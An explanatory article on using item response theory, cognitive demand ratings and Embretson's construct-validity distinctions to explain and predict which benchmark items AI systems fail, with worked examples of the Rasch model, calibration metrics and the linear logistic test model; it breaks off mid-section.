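# Explaining What Makes Test Items Hard for AI Systems: Cognitive Demand Profiles and Construct Theory

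## Items, difficulty and ability in tests of AI systems

Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental attributes with tests. Its basic unit is the item, a single question or problem in a test, and one of its long-standing questions is why people fail some items more often than others. The same question now arises for AI systems. Developers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with known answers, and usually report a single score, the share of items the system solved. A research program associated with the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo tries to explain these scores. Its members rate each item on scales of cognitive demand, such as reasoning, knowledge and attention, and use the ratings to predict which items a system will fail.

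*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the central publication of that program, begins with the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model scored 79.8% on a benchmark drawn from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Someone who knows only this score must give every item in the benchmark the same chance of success, about 80%, however easy or hard the item is. The same score could come from a system that solves all the algebra problems and fails all the geometry problems, or from one that fails a random fifth of the items. Someone who wants to use the system for algebra needs to know which of these it is but cannot tell from the score.

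### Difficulty and the Rasch model

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of test-takers who fail it. If 100 language models attempt an item and 70 fail, its difficulty is 0.70. But the same item would have a higher difficulty if the 100 models were weaker.

Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, deals with this by placing test-takers and items on one common scale. Each test-taker has an ability, written θ, and each item has a difficulty, written b. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of success depends only on the distance between the two:

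P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

For a test-taker with ability θ = 1 and an item with difficulty b = 0, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance of success P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. With θ = 0 and b = 1, P falls to about 0.27. When ability and difficulty are equal, P is 0.5, so a test-taker's ability is the difficulty at which they succeed half the time. Both are measured in logits. Raising ability by one logit, or lowering difficulty by one logit, multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

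Nobody can observe θ or b directly. The analyst estimates them from a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item, and a one or a zero in each cell, by finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applies a Rasch-type analysis to language models instead of students. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed a larger dataset of some 14 million responses from 1,000 open-weights models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The items were the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. Their version of the model has a second number for each item, its discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The difficulties ran from −5.00 to 7.12. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large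 Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for estimating these quantities, which is that plain accuracy counts all questions alike, including those that nearly every model solves and those that separate strong models from weak ones.

Such an analysis still only summarizes which systems failed which items. Two items can have the same b but be hard for different reasons. Suppose one asks for the product of two six-digit numbers and the other for the name of the second mayor of a small town. A system whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering each correctly. It may fail the multiplication because it drops a digit partway through the calculation, and it may fail the other item because it never learned the name. Training in arithmetic would help with the first item but not the second.

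MMLU has items of both kinds, and Paquin and Jain argue that its single score mixes fact retrieval with multi-step reasoning. They fitted a model with two abilities, one for science and mathematics subjects and one for the rest. This split separates reasoning from retrieval only roughly, since college biology is full of facts and formal logic falls on the non-science side. The two-ability model predicted held-out responses better than a one-ability model did, but the two abilities correlated at 0.965, so systems that did well on one part nearly always did well on the other. A single ranking of these systems is therefore adequate for many purposes. The high correlation also means that the sample had few systems that would solve one kind of item and fail the other, which are the systems that would show that two equally difficult items require different things.

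### Why the estimates depend on the group tested

Part of this dependence comes from how the scale's zero is chosen. The Rasch formula contains only the difference θ − b, so adding 2 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The analyst therefore has to fix the zero by convention, often at the average ability of the group. If the next generation of systems is two logits stronger on average, an item that used to have b = 2 will then have b = 0. Analysts can correct for this by giving both groups some of the same items and using them to measure how far the scale has moved. They can do less about an item that every system solves, because its best-fitting difficulty tends to minus infinity and the item no longer helps to tell the systems apart.

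A common zero does not help when the items' order of difficulty changes between groups of systems. Suppose that 100 systems attempt the multiplication and the mayor question. Fifty are small systems trained to work through problems in steps, which solve the multiplication but cannot recall the mayor's name. The other fifty are large systems without that training, which recall the name but get the multiplication wrong. Half the systems therefore fail each item. A year later the group consists of 80 small systems and 20 large ones. Now 20% fail the multiplication and 80% fail the mayor question, although neither item has changed. If the Rasch model held exactly, the gap between the two difficulties would be the same in every group. The model holds only where one ability is enough to account for all the items, and these two items depend on different abilities.

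Differential item functioning occurs when test-takers of equal ability, but from different groups, have unequal chances of answering an item correctly. It occurs among people as well as AI systems, but human populations change slowly, so a test publisher who calibrates items on this year's fifteen-year-olds can expect the results to be roughly right for next year's. New AI systems appear every few months, often trained with a new method. In the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues infer that researchers would have to reconsider every year any result that depends on a population of models. They point to two studies, a few months apart, that used factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying abilities behind many correlated scores. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the benchmark results of language models, whereas Ilić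 and Gignac found one. Zhou and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the studies used different samples of models.

The sample of models is also partly accidental. Paquin and Jain took their 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, where many entries are variants of one another. They counted 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of base family and size. When they split the models at random into two halves of 500 and estimated the difficulties separately, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. Because both halves come from the same leaderboard, this supports the estimates for that population but doesn't establish whether they would hold for another. Paquin and Jain did find differential item functioning between model families within the sample. Many studies have far fewer models, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* warns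 that calibration from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than calibration from large human samples.

Difficulties can also shift with the language of the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the difficulties of benchmark items in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the items functioned differently from their English versions, with a high of 63% for Swahili and for Telugu. On MMLU the average was 31.8%. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Translation also changes the item itself, and a clumsy translation could make an easy problem hard, so this is not a clean case of a changed population. But the arithmetic in a word problem is the same in Swahili as in English, so it can't explain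 the shifts on MGSM.

### Performance and ability

Performance is a system's score on a given set of items, so it depends on both the system and the items, whereas ability is supposed to belong to the system alone. A system with ability θ = 1 will score about 73% on a benchmark whose items all have difficulty b = 0, and about 27% on one whose items all have b = 2. A benchmark's designers can cause such a drop by removing the easy items, without changing the system's ability. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against reading scores as amounts of capability, since 70% on one collection of logical-reasoning benchmarks need not indicate more capability than 50% on another.

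It is doubtful that IRT supplies the kind of ability needed here, because it estimates θ from the same table of responses as b, and the estimate can change when other systems enter the table. Zhou and colleagues keep the 50% point as the definition of ability but replace the scale with demand levels, which are ratings of the items themselves, made without looking at any responses. A system's ability is then the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

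The Rasch formula cannot be applied to an item that nobody has tried, because b is estimated from responses. A hospital or law firm that wants to know whether a system will answer a new question correctly therefore needs a predictor that works from the question itself. The linear logistic test model, a relative of the Rasch model, does this by computing difficulty from features of the item.

### How to judge a prediction of success

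When such a predictor estimates the probability that the system will succeed on each new item, researchers score the predictor in two ways, because it can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose a system solves three items, to which the predictor had assigned success probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and fails two, to which it had assigned 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher probability in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A predictor that assigns the system's average accuracy to every item, such as 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, also gets 0.5 because every pair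 is a tie, so the average does not help anyone pick out the items the system will fail.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. To compute it, one groups items with similar predictions, takes the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of items in its group. Suppose a system solves 70 of 100 items with a prediction of 0.8 and 34 of another 100 with a prediction of 0.3. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.04, so the ECE is 0.07. The average-accuracy predictor has an ECE of 0 if the items come from the benchmark on which the average was taken, because it predicts 0.798 for every item and the system solves 79.8% of them. A predictor can also separate successes from failures perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. One that gives 0.9 to every success and 0.8 to every failure has an AUROC of 1, even though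 the system solves none of the items given 0.8.

Both measures can give a good score to a predictor that has learned very little about difficulty. Suppose a system solves 90 of the 100 items in benchmark A and 20 of the 100 items in benchmark B. A predictor that recognizes only which benchmark an item comes from will assign a 0.9 probability of success to every item in A and 0.2 to every item in B. Its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.85, although it cannot distinguish between items within the same benchmark. A similar problem occurs with real data. Paquin and Jain tried to predict the difficulty of MMLU items from their text with a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers. The encoder accounted for 12.7% of the variance in difficulty, while the name of the subject alone accounted for 13.5%.

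Out-of-distribution testing addresses this problem by testing the predictor on tasks or benchmarks that were absent from its training. The predictor in the example has no basis for predicting results on items from a new benchmark C. A predictor that had learned that long calculations lower this system's chances of success could still rank C's items if their calculations differed in length. Zhou and colleagues test their predictors in three settings. In the easiest, the test items come from the same tasks as the training items. In the second they hold out whole tasks, and in the third, whole benchmarks.

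Success in the harder settings would be some evidence on the main question of whether difficulty can be explained by what an item requires. To test such an explanation, analysts must use it to predict results before seeing them, rather than attribute failures to "reasoning" afterwards. For example, if the multiplication is hard because a solver must keep track of many intermediate results, then systems should fail more often as the numbers get longer, and rewriting the question in plainer words should make little difference.

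Paquin and Jain measured nine features of each item's text, including the rarity of its words, the density of names and the longest chain of logical operations. Together these accounted for 3.6% of the variance in difficulty. They note that studies of human tests reach 10 to 30%, but on tests whose items are all of one type, whereas MMLU has 57 subjects. They conclude from the encoder's low figure that no method could recover most of the difficulty from the text. That conclusion is too strong, because a small encoder is only one of many methods. Raters of cognitive demand try to judge what a solver would need to do, whereas the nine features come from word lists and automatic parses of the question.

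## Construct representation and nomothetic span

A rating of cognitive demand is a claim about what a solver has to do, and psychologists had to decide how to support such claims long before anyone tested language models. The American psychologist Susan Embretson addressed this problem in a 1983 *Psychological Bulletin* article, "Construct Validity: Construct Representation Versus Nomothetic Span". Some later works, such as *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), list the article under her earlier name, Whitely.

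A construct is the unobserved attribute that a test's designers want to measure, such as reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from the test's scores. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach & Meehl, 1955) introduced the nomological network, a set of stated relations that link constructs to one another and to observable results. On their account, a reasoning test gains support when its scores correlate with memory tests, school grades and other measures in the pattern the network implies. This evidence comes from differences between people, and a test can have plenty of it even if nobody knows how people solve the items. Embretson therefore separated the question of how people solve a test's items from the question of what their scores correlate with.

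### What the two terms mean

Construct representation consists of the processes, strategies and knowledge that people apply directly in solving a test's items. Researchers study it by changing a feature of the items and recording the effect on responses. Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, require evidence from these experiments, from mathematical models of performance and from eye-tracking studies.

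In a mental rotation item, for example, a test-taker sees two drawings and judges whether they show the same object from different angles. If people do this by turning the object in their minds, much as they would turn a physical object, then larger angles should take them longer. *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* reports that the angle predicted both response time and item difficulty. Together, these results support the theory better than difficulty alone would, because many things could make an item hard without increasing response time in proportion to the angle.

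Strategies are part of the definition because people can reach the same answer in different ways. Yang and Embretson give the example of a quantitative reasoning test whose takers rely mainly on information in the wrong answer options. Someone could do well on such a test by eliminating implausible options, so a high score would not show that they can work from the problem to its solution. AI systems might also score well on multiple-choice benchmarks in this way.

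Nomothetic span is the pattern of relations between test scores and other measures, which researchers estimate by giving both to the same people and correlating the results. In *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018) say that scores should correlate often and strongly with other tests of the same construct. The expected strength of a correlation depends on the other measure. *Development and Validation of the Computerised Adaptive Beat Alignment Test (CA-BAT)* cites an earlier test of beat perception whose scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.36 with people's reports of their own musical training, singing and other musical traits. Correlations this low could mean that the test was poor, that people judge their own musicality badly, or that hearing a beat is a small part of being musical.

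### Why each needs its own evidence

Embretson starts from the premise that a response results from what a person does with an item, so scores depend on processes whether or not anyone has identified them. Researchers have to compare items to identify these processes, because the evidence for a process is how responses change when an item requires more or less of it. Finding a test's nomothetic span requires comparing people instead.

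In the table of responses behind a Rasch analysis, item difficulties come from the columns and people's scores come from the rows. A researcher may be able to explain why some items have more failures than others without knowing why some people do. A correlation between two tests also cannot identify the processes behind either. The scores may correlate because both tests require the same process, because both have long instructions that poor readers misunderstand, or because both cover subjects that the same schools teach well.

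Embretson nevertheless thought that representation helps to explain span. If people differ in how well they carry out each process a test requires, researchers who know those processes can work out which other measures the scores should correlate with, and why. Suppose that scores on a rotation test are the sum of two independent abilities, rotating objects and reading the instructions, that people vary equally in both, and that grades in a technical drawing course depend only on rotation. The correlation between the test and the grades will then be 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the designers simplify the instructions so that reading contributes only a quarter as much variance as rotation, the correlation will rise to 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. Someone who knew only the original correlation could not have predicted this rise or learned that the test required reading.

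### Tests with one, both or neither

Loe and colleagues examined both properties in a single test, in which the test-taker supplies the next number or numbers in a series. A computer program generates the series from templates that each call for one or more of five mental operations. In the series 1, 2, 4, 7, for example, the test-taker has to notice that the increments grow by one, so the next number is 11. In 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, 6, 4, 8, the test-taker has to notice that two series alternate, so the next numbers are 5 and 10.

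The 570 participants answered items from eleven templates. Difficulties computed from the five operations correlated at 0.83 with the difficulties from a Rasch analysis, so the operations accounted for 69% of the variance in difficulty. Complex changes in the increments added the most difficulty and alternating series the least. Of the participants, 390 also took a short test of general cognitive ability. Their scores on it correlated with those on the two forms of the number series test at 0.60 and 0.66, or 0.79 and 0.84 after correction for measurement error.

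This is good evidence of span, at least with respect to that one ability test. The evidence about processes is weaker than the 69% figure may make it seem. Loe and colleagues estimated the effect of each operation from the same responses that they then accounted for, so the figure measures how well the account fits, not how well it predicts new items. They also tried an older account by Holzman, Pellegrino and Glaser, which has four components instead of five. The difficulties computed from the two accounts correlated at 0.98, partly because the older account's item codes are combinations of the newer ones. A statistical comparison favored the newer account, but item difficulties alone gave little basis for choosing between the two descriptions of what people do.

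General intelligence tests often have wide span, but Loe and colleagues note that researchers still dispute their construct representation. Carpenter, Just and Shell offered one partial account for Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of figures. They argued that problems are hardest when they require people to hold many rules, or difficult ones, in working memory. An employer who only wants to predict job performance may not need such an account, but someone who writes new items or coaches test-takers in a new strategy does, because the old correlations may then no longer hold.

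A test can also have well-understood processes but low correlations with other measures, which Loe and colleagues say is not unusual. For example, if a group of pilots are all equally good at rotation and solve 95% of items at 30 degrees but 60% at 150 degrees, the angle explains why some items are harder. But the pilots' scores differ only by luck, so they will not correlate reliably with anything. In a more varied group, the same test could correlate well with other spatial tests. Low span can therefore result from the choice of people rather than a fault in the theory of the items.

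A test in which each person predicts thirty coin tosses, with new tosses for each person, has neither property. No feature of the items explains the small differences in how often people fail them, and the scores have no stable relation to other measures. The test still produces a score for everyone and a ranking from best to worst.

### Later versions and objections

In 2001 Embretson and Joanna Gorin argued in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* that test designers should use cognitive theory to decide what features items will have, instead of using it to analyze finished items. Embretson's generated matrix items are the best-known result of this approach. In 2007 she replied in *Educational Researcher* to Lissitz and Samuelsen, who wanted to base the meaning of educational tests on evidence internal to the tests. She agreed that internal evidence establishes what a test measures,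 but she kept relations with other measures as part of a single system of validity evidence.

Yang and Embretson's chapter places the distinction between construct representation and nomothetic span within Samuel Messick's broader account of validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1994) objected to the traditional division of validity into three separate types that could substitute for one another. He proposed a single concept, in which Yang and Embretson count six aspects. They put construct representation under the substantive aspect, which covers the processes behind responses. Correlations with other tests fall under the external aspect. In this scheme, a high correlation with another test can't make up for missing evidence about processes.

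The most serious objection to Embretson's account is that score differences between people need not come from the processes that make items hard. Suppose Ann needs one second plus 0.02 seconds per degree to solve a rotation item, and Ben needs two seconds plus 0.02 seconds per degree. Ann takes 2 seconds at 50 degrees and 4 at 150, while Ben takes 3 and 5. The angle explains all the variation between items for each of them. But they rotate at the same rate, so the one-second difference between them comes from something else, such as how quickly they take in the drawings. If speed on this test correlates with success at some job, rotation may have nothing to do with that correlation.

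Underwood's 1975 paper *Individual Differences as a Crucible in Theory Construction* partly answers this by proposing that experimental psychologists frame their theories so that differences between people would test them immediately. A rotation theorist would have to predict, for instance, that people whose times rise less steeply with the angle will also do better on other tasks that require rotation. If they don't, the theorist has misidentified the process or is wrong about what the other tasks require. Underwood's proposal lets theorists test whether the processes behind difficulty also produce differences between people, which they might otherwise assume, but it does not guarantee a positive result.

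Researchers must also decide how detailed an account of processes should be. Yang and Embretson discuss a tutoring program for LISP, a programming language, that represents the student's knowledge as many detailed rules. These rules capture 80% of students' errors but apply to very little outside the exercises they were written for. *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task* makes the related point that each type of item needs its own model of difficulty, so a model for figural matrices will not work for verbal analogies. Demand scales that cover many benchmarks take the opposite approach and apply the same scales to every type of item. A scale for reasoning has to mean the same thing in a physics problem and a legal question, and its broad levels will leave out much of what makes one physics problem harder than another. Whether the gain in generality is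 worth this loss depends on how well the ratings predict results on unfamiliar kinds of items.

### Factor analyses of AI systems as evidence of span

Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of language models, and Ilić and Gignac found one. Both are studies of nomothetic span because they work from correlations between scores on different tests. Burnell and colleagues called their factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Researchers choose such names by looking at which tests load on the same factor, but the analysis contains no information about what the items in those tests require.

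*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzes a larger sample than Burnell's, 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks, and finds a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance in scores. Every benchmark's loading, which here is its correlation with the factor, was above 0.76. The paper takes this as strong evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same construct. The first conclusion is reasonable if "general capability" means only that systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The correlations don't establish the second, because scores on two tests can be correlated even when the tests require different abilities.

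Model size may make benchmark scores correlate, much as age makes shoe size correlate with vocabulary among children aged six to twelve. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factors extracted from benchmark scores often stand in for the number of parameters, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. He fitted public leaderboard results with a statistical model in which size influences a system's capabilities and these capabilities determine its scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for size then disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted results on held-out benchmarks better than capabilities from an alternative based on scaling laws (formulas that relate performance to size). This accounts better for the correlations between benchmarks, but size does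 not identify the process by which a model solves an item. A larger model may solve more items because it has stored more facts or because it can carry out longer calculations, and Kearns's analysis does not separate these explanations for a given item.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model a single capability score and finds that these scores predict benchmark results well. The paper also cites an analysis by Burnham of essentially the same data, which found a second component, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because this profile is common among Anthropic's Claude models. The name does not explain why strong coding should go with weak vision, so it offers no guidance on which coding problems a new Claude model will fail or whether the next generation will still be weak at mathematics.

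Analyses of this kind also need a population of systems, so their results depend on which systems are sampled. Construct representation can be studied in a single system, provided that system answers enough items. This is hard with people, who get tired and learn from earlier items. As *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out, an AI system can start each evaluation afresh, and the test can be orders of magnitude longer than one for people.

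Models that predict difficulty from item features, including ratings of demand, are attempts at construct representation. But most of them use existing benchmarks, where demands tend to occur together. A hard physics question, for example, usually requires both more knowledge and more reasoning than an easy one. If a system fails the hard question, the ratings alone may not show which demand caused the failure. To find out, an experimenter would vary one demand while holding the other constant, for instance by supplying the necessary facts in the question.

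### What a process could be in a language model

Embretson could assume that people have mental processes and ask which ones a test requires. It is less obvious what that question means for a language model. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has argued that a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. *Position* builds on this definition and acknowledges that establishing such a cause is still hard. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the requirement is too strong for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. He recommends returning to Cronbach and Meehl's approach, defining constructs by their relations to one another and starting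 from theories of human abilities.

Freiesleben's proposal suits the study of nomothetic span. Researchers could use it to work out which benchmarks should correlate if they measure reasoning, and it would discourage them from calling a single task "reasoning". But explaining why one logic puzzle is harder than another requires a theory of how a system solves them, which a network of relations between abilities does not provide. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues for a similar change of emphasis in psychology, from nomological networks to the evaluation of explanatory theories.

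Such a theory need not claim that a model possesses reasoning, because it can posit much narrower processes, as Embretson did. For items about folding paper shapes, she and Waxman distinguished encoding the figure, attaching its parts, folding them and confirming the result. An equally narrow claim about a language model would be that it multiplies two six-digit numbers by computing partial products and carrying digits from one column to the next. If so, it should fail more often on pairs of numbers that require more carries, even when the number of digits stays the same, and its mistakes should cluster in the columns that receive a carry. If the model instead recalls products it has seen before, the familiarity of the numbers should affect its accuracy more than the number of carries does.

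Studies of language models need a substitute for response times, which helped to test the theory of mental rotation. A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. The number of tokens it writes before answering is therefore a closer counterpart to human response time than seconds are. It may also help to alter an intermediate result in the text and see whether the final answer changes. If it does not, the model probably did not use that step, however sensible the step looked.

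The most direct evidence would come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. Freiesleben finds the results so far fragmentary, because researchers have mainly identified mechanisms for narrow topics and tasks, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or adding numbers. He does not think these support claims about reasoning in general. This is less of a drawback for Embretson's purposes, since explaining item difficulty requires identifying processes about as narrow as addition. If researchers could disable the part of a network that handles carrying, and the model then failed addition items that require carrying but still solved the others, they would have good evidence of what makes those items hard for it.

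The objection about Ann and Ben applies to models too. As the number of carries rises, two models' failure rates may increase equally, while one model loses another ten points because it puts its answers in the wrong format. The number of carries then explains which items are hard for each model but not why their scores differ. Demand ratings are also the same for every system, so they can't show how a particular model reached its answer. A high reasoning rating means that working out the answer takes a lot of reasoning, but a model that has seen the question before can answer correctly without it.

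## Writing a theory of difficulty as an equation

The claim that carrying digits makes multiplication hard implies that a problem with six carries is harder than one with two, but not how much harder. It also leaves open how carries compare with other demands, such as longer numbers. If the theorist states how much difficulty each demand adds, data can contradict the theory in many more ways, because the predicted size of every difference between items can be wrong. In 1973, the Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer gave such theories a standard form, the linear logistic test model (LLTM).

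### The Q-matrix and the LLTM

The theorist begins with a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each demand. Each cell records how much of the demand the item carries, either as a count or as a one or zero for present or absent. Because the entries come from analyzing the items, the theorist can fill in a row for an item that nobody has tried. The LLTM then makes difficulty a weighted sum of the entries:

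b_i = Σ q_ik η_k + c

Here q_ik is the amount of demand k in item i, η_k is the difficulty in logits that each unit of demand k adds, and c is a constant that sets the scale's zero. The analyst substitutes this sum for the difficulty in the Rasch formula and finds the weights η_k that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

Suppose a theory says that figure puzzles get harder with the number of rules a solver must find and the number of elements, or separate shapes, in the figure. If each rule adds 0.6 logits, each element adds 0.3, and c = −1.5, an item with two rules and three elements has a difficulty of 1.2 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.6 logits.

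| Item | Rules | Elements | Difficulty b | Chance of success at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.79 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| C (untried) | 4 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.31 |

Item C tests the theory. If 200 people with abilities close to 1 attempt it, about 62 should solve it. If 110 do, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, and the theorist has to give up the weights, the choice of demands, or the assumption that demands add together.

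Analysts can also test the theory on items that people have already tried. They estimate a separate difficulty for each item with the ordinary Rasch model and compare these with the difficulties that the LLTM computes from the demands. Latimer, who applied the model to reading, lists three ways to compare them, which are plotting one set against the other, correlating the two, and running a likelihood-ratio test. With 30 items, the Rasch model has 29 free difficulties, because one is used to set the zero point of the scale, whereas the LLTM for the puzzles has two weights. The LLTM must therefore fit somewhat worse, and the likelihood-ratio test checks whether it fits worse than having 27 fewer parameters would explain. If the theory is exactly right, the test statistic averages about 27 and exceeds 40 only one time in twenty.

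With enough responses, this test will reject almost any theory, because it can detect even a slight error in one item's difficulty. Researchers therefore often rely on the correlation, as Loe and colleagues did for number series. Small errors lower a correlation only slightly, but there is no natural threshold below which the theory fails.

### Two theories of reading items

Latimer's study shows how much theory can go into a Q-matrix. The psychologist Walter Kintsch had proposed that readers break a text into propositions, each made of a relation and the things it relates, so that "Mary bakes a cake" becomes (BAKE, MARY, CAKE). Readers process these propositions in cycles, one batch per cycle. They keep a few propositions in short-term memory and connect the next batch to them through shared terms. If nothing connects, readers retrieve an earlier proposition from long-term memory, which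 Kintsch called a reinstatement, or infer the missing link. If they have attached something in the wrong place, they must later reorganize what they have built.

These four operations (cycles, reinstatements, inferences and reorganizations) were the columns of the Q-matrix. To fill it in, Latimer worked through each passage using memory limits based on values that Kintsch had considered. Poorer readers were assumed to take in about ten propositions at a time and keep three, and better readers to take in fifteen and keep seven. With these limits, poorer readers would need five cycles, two reinstatements, three inferences and three reorganizations for a passage about English buccaneers, while better readers would need only three cycles and one inference.

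The participants were 200 naval trainees with an average age of sixteen and a half. Latimer prepared a more coherent and a less coherent version of each of ten passages and analyzed the trainees' answers to questions about them. Counts of the four operations accounted for most of the variation in difficulty. This result is more impressive because the counts came from a worked-out procedure rather than from someone's impression of how hard each passage was. But the less coherent versions required more operations of several kinds at once, so the good fit is stronger evidence for the whole set of operations than for the separate weight of any one.

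Kintsch's account also stops once the reader has understood the passage, but someone taking a multiple-choice test still has to pick an answer. Embretson and Wetzel (1987), in *Component latent trait models for paragraph comprehension tests*, therefore divided the work into two stages, text representation and response decision. They compared several existing accounts of what makes items hard. One used the propositional structure of the text, following Kintsch and van Dijk. Another used word frequency and counts of surface features, and a third sorted questions into levels by their relation to the text. Embretson and Wetzel also built new models that combined features from these accounts and used the LLTM to estimate how much each feature contributed to difficulty.

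The successful models used a broad range of features from both stages. Embretson and Wetzel concluded that test developers could screen items for difficulty before giving them to anyone. They also found that the two stages involve different ability dimensions. A single reading score therefore combines skill at understanding passages with skill at choosing answers, so two people with the same score may need different help.

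*Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (Hwang, Kim and Lee, 2025) cites Embretson and Wetzel for the finding that decision features were more closely tied to difficulty than text features were. Decision features include how much of the passage a reader has to consult and how far the answer's wording departs from it. For example, a statement that draws a conclusion from two distant sentences is harder to verify than one that repeats a sentence of the passage. *Item Difficulty Modeling of Paragraph Comprehension Items* (Gorin and Embretson, 2006) found a sharper contrast on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, where decision features predicted difficulty and text features did not. Differences in difficulty among these items therefore came mainly from the questions and their answer options. This need not mean that dense prose is easy to read, because if the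 passages were all about equally dense, text features could have predicted little.

Rating features like these for a large benchmark takes a lot of expert time. Hwang and colleagues tested whether language models could do it, using 776 statements about passages that experts had rated for the amount of evidence needed and the degree of rewording. On a measure that gives every category equal weight, the best of eight models scored 74.8 out of 100 on the first rating and 82.0 on a three-level version of the second. The models sometimes answered an item correctly but misidentified the sentences they had relied on. This is a serious problem if a model has to report its own processes, but a smaller one for a Q-matrix, whose entries describe the item. Agreement with experts also doesn't show that the rated features make items hard.

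### Relaxing the assumptions

The LLTM assumes that the demands fully explain an item's difficulty. Two puzzles with two rules and three elements must therefore be equally hard, even if one involves rotating an arrow and the other a hexagon, whose rotation is harder to see. Later versions add an error term for each item, so that b_i = Σ q_ik η_k + c + ε_i, where ε_i is the part of the difficulty that the demands don't explain. The error term also makes the estimated uncertainty in the weights more realistic. A million responses to ten items give precise estimates of those ten difficulties, but still provide only ten cases for estimating how much a rule adds to difficulty.

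Even a theory that predicts difficulty well can leave much of the variance unexplained. In a study of Embretson's matrix test, Yang and Embretson used regression, which allows for prediction errors, to predict the difficulties of 150 items from their features. The items were five variants of each of 30 abstract structures. Two features of the structure, the number of distinct elements and memory load, accounted for 57.5% of the variance in difficulty. Memory load is the number of relations a solver tries before finding the ones the item uses. Each unit of memory load added about 0.20 logits to difficulty, and each element added about 0.17. Adding three features of the display, such as whether shapes were distorted, raised the variance explained only to 61.2%.

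The remaining error had a standard deviation of about 0.90 logits. A person with a 50% chance of solving an item of the predicted difficulty would have a 29% chance if the item were 0.90 logits harder than predicted, and a 71% chance if it were 0.90 logits easier. So although the regression is strong evidence that memory load matters across the whole test, it predicts the difficulty of a single item only roughly.

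The LLTM also restricts the weights to be the same for every test-taker. Explanatory item response models, which Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson set out in a 2004 book, include the LLTM as a special case and allow the weights to differ between people or groups. Suppose an extra rule adds 0.6 logits for most AI systems but only 0.2 for systems trained to reason in steps, while everything else in the puzzle example stays the same. Item C then has a difficulty of 1.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. This differential item functioning should grow with the number of rules. Without the equation, an analyst could only report which items functioned differently.

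### Compensatory and non-compensatory demands

The LLTM also gives each test-taker a single ability. If a model includes several abilities, the theorist has to decide whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Demands are compensatory when it can. For example, a student can solve an integral by recalling the standard result or by deriving it, so good reasoning can make up for patchy knowledge. Demands are non-compensatory when the test-taker has to meet every one of them. Someone who knows no Finnish will fail a word problem written in Finnish, however good they are at arithmetic.

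Embretson's multicomponent latent trait model, which she published as Whitely in 1980, is non-compensatory. Each component of the task has its own ability and difficulty, and the chance of solving the item is the product of the chances of completing each component:

P = Π 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_k − b_ik)))

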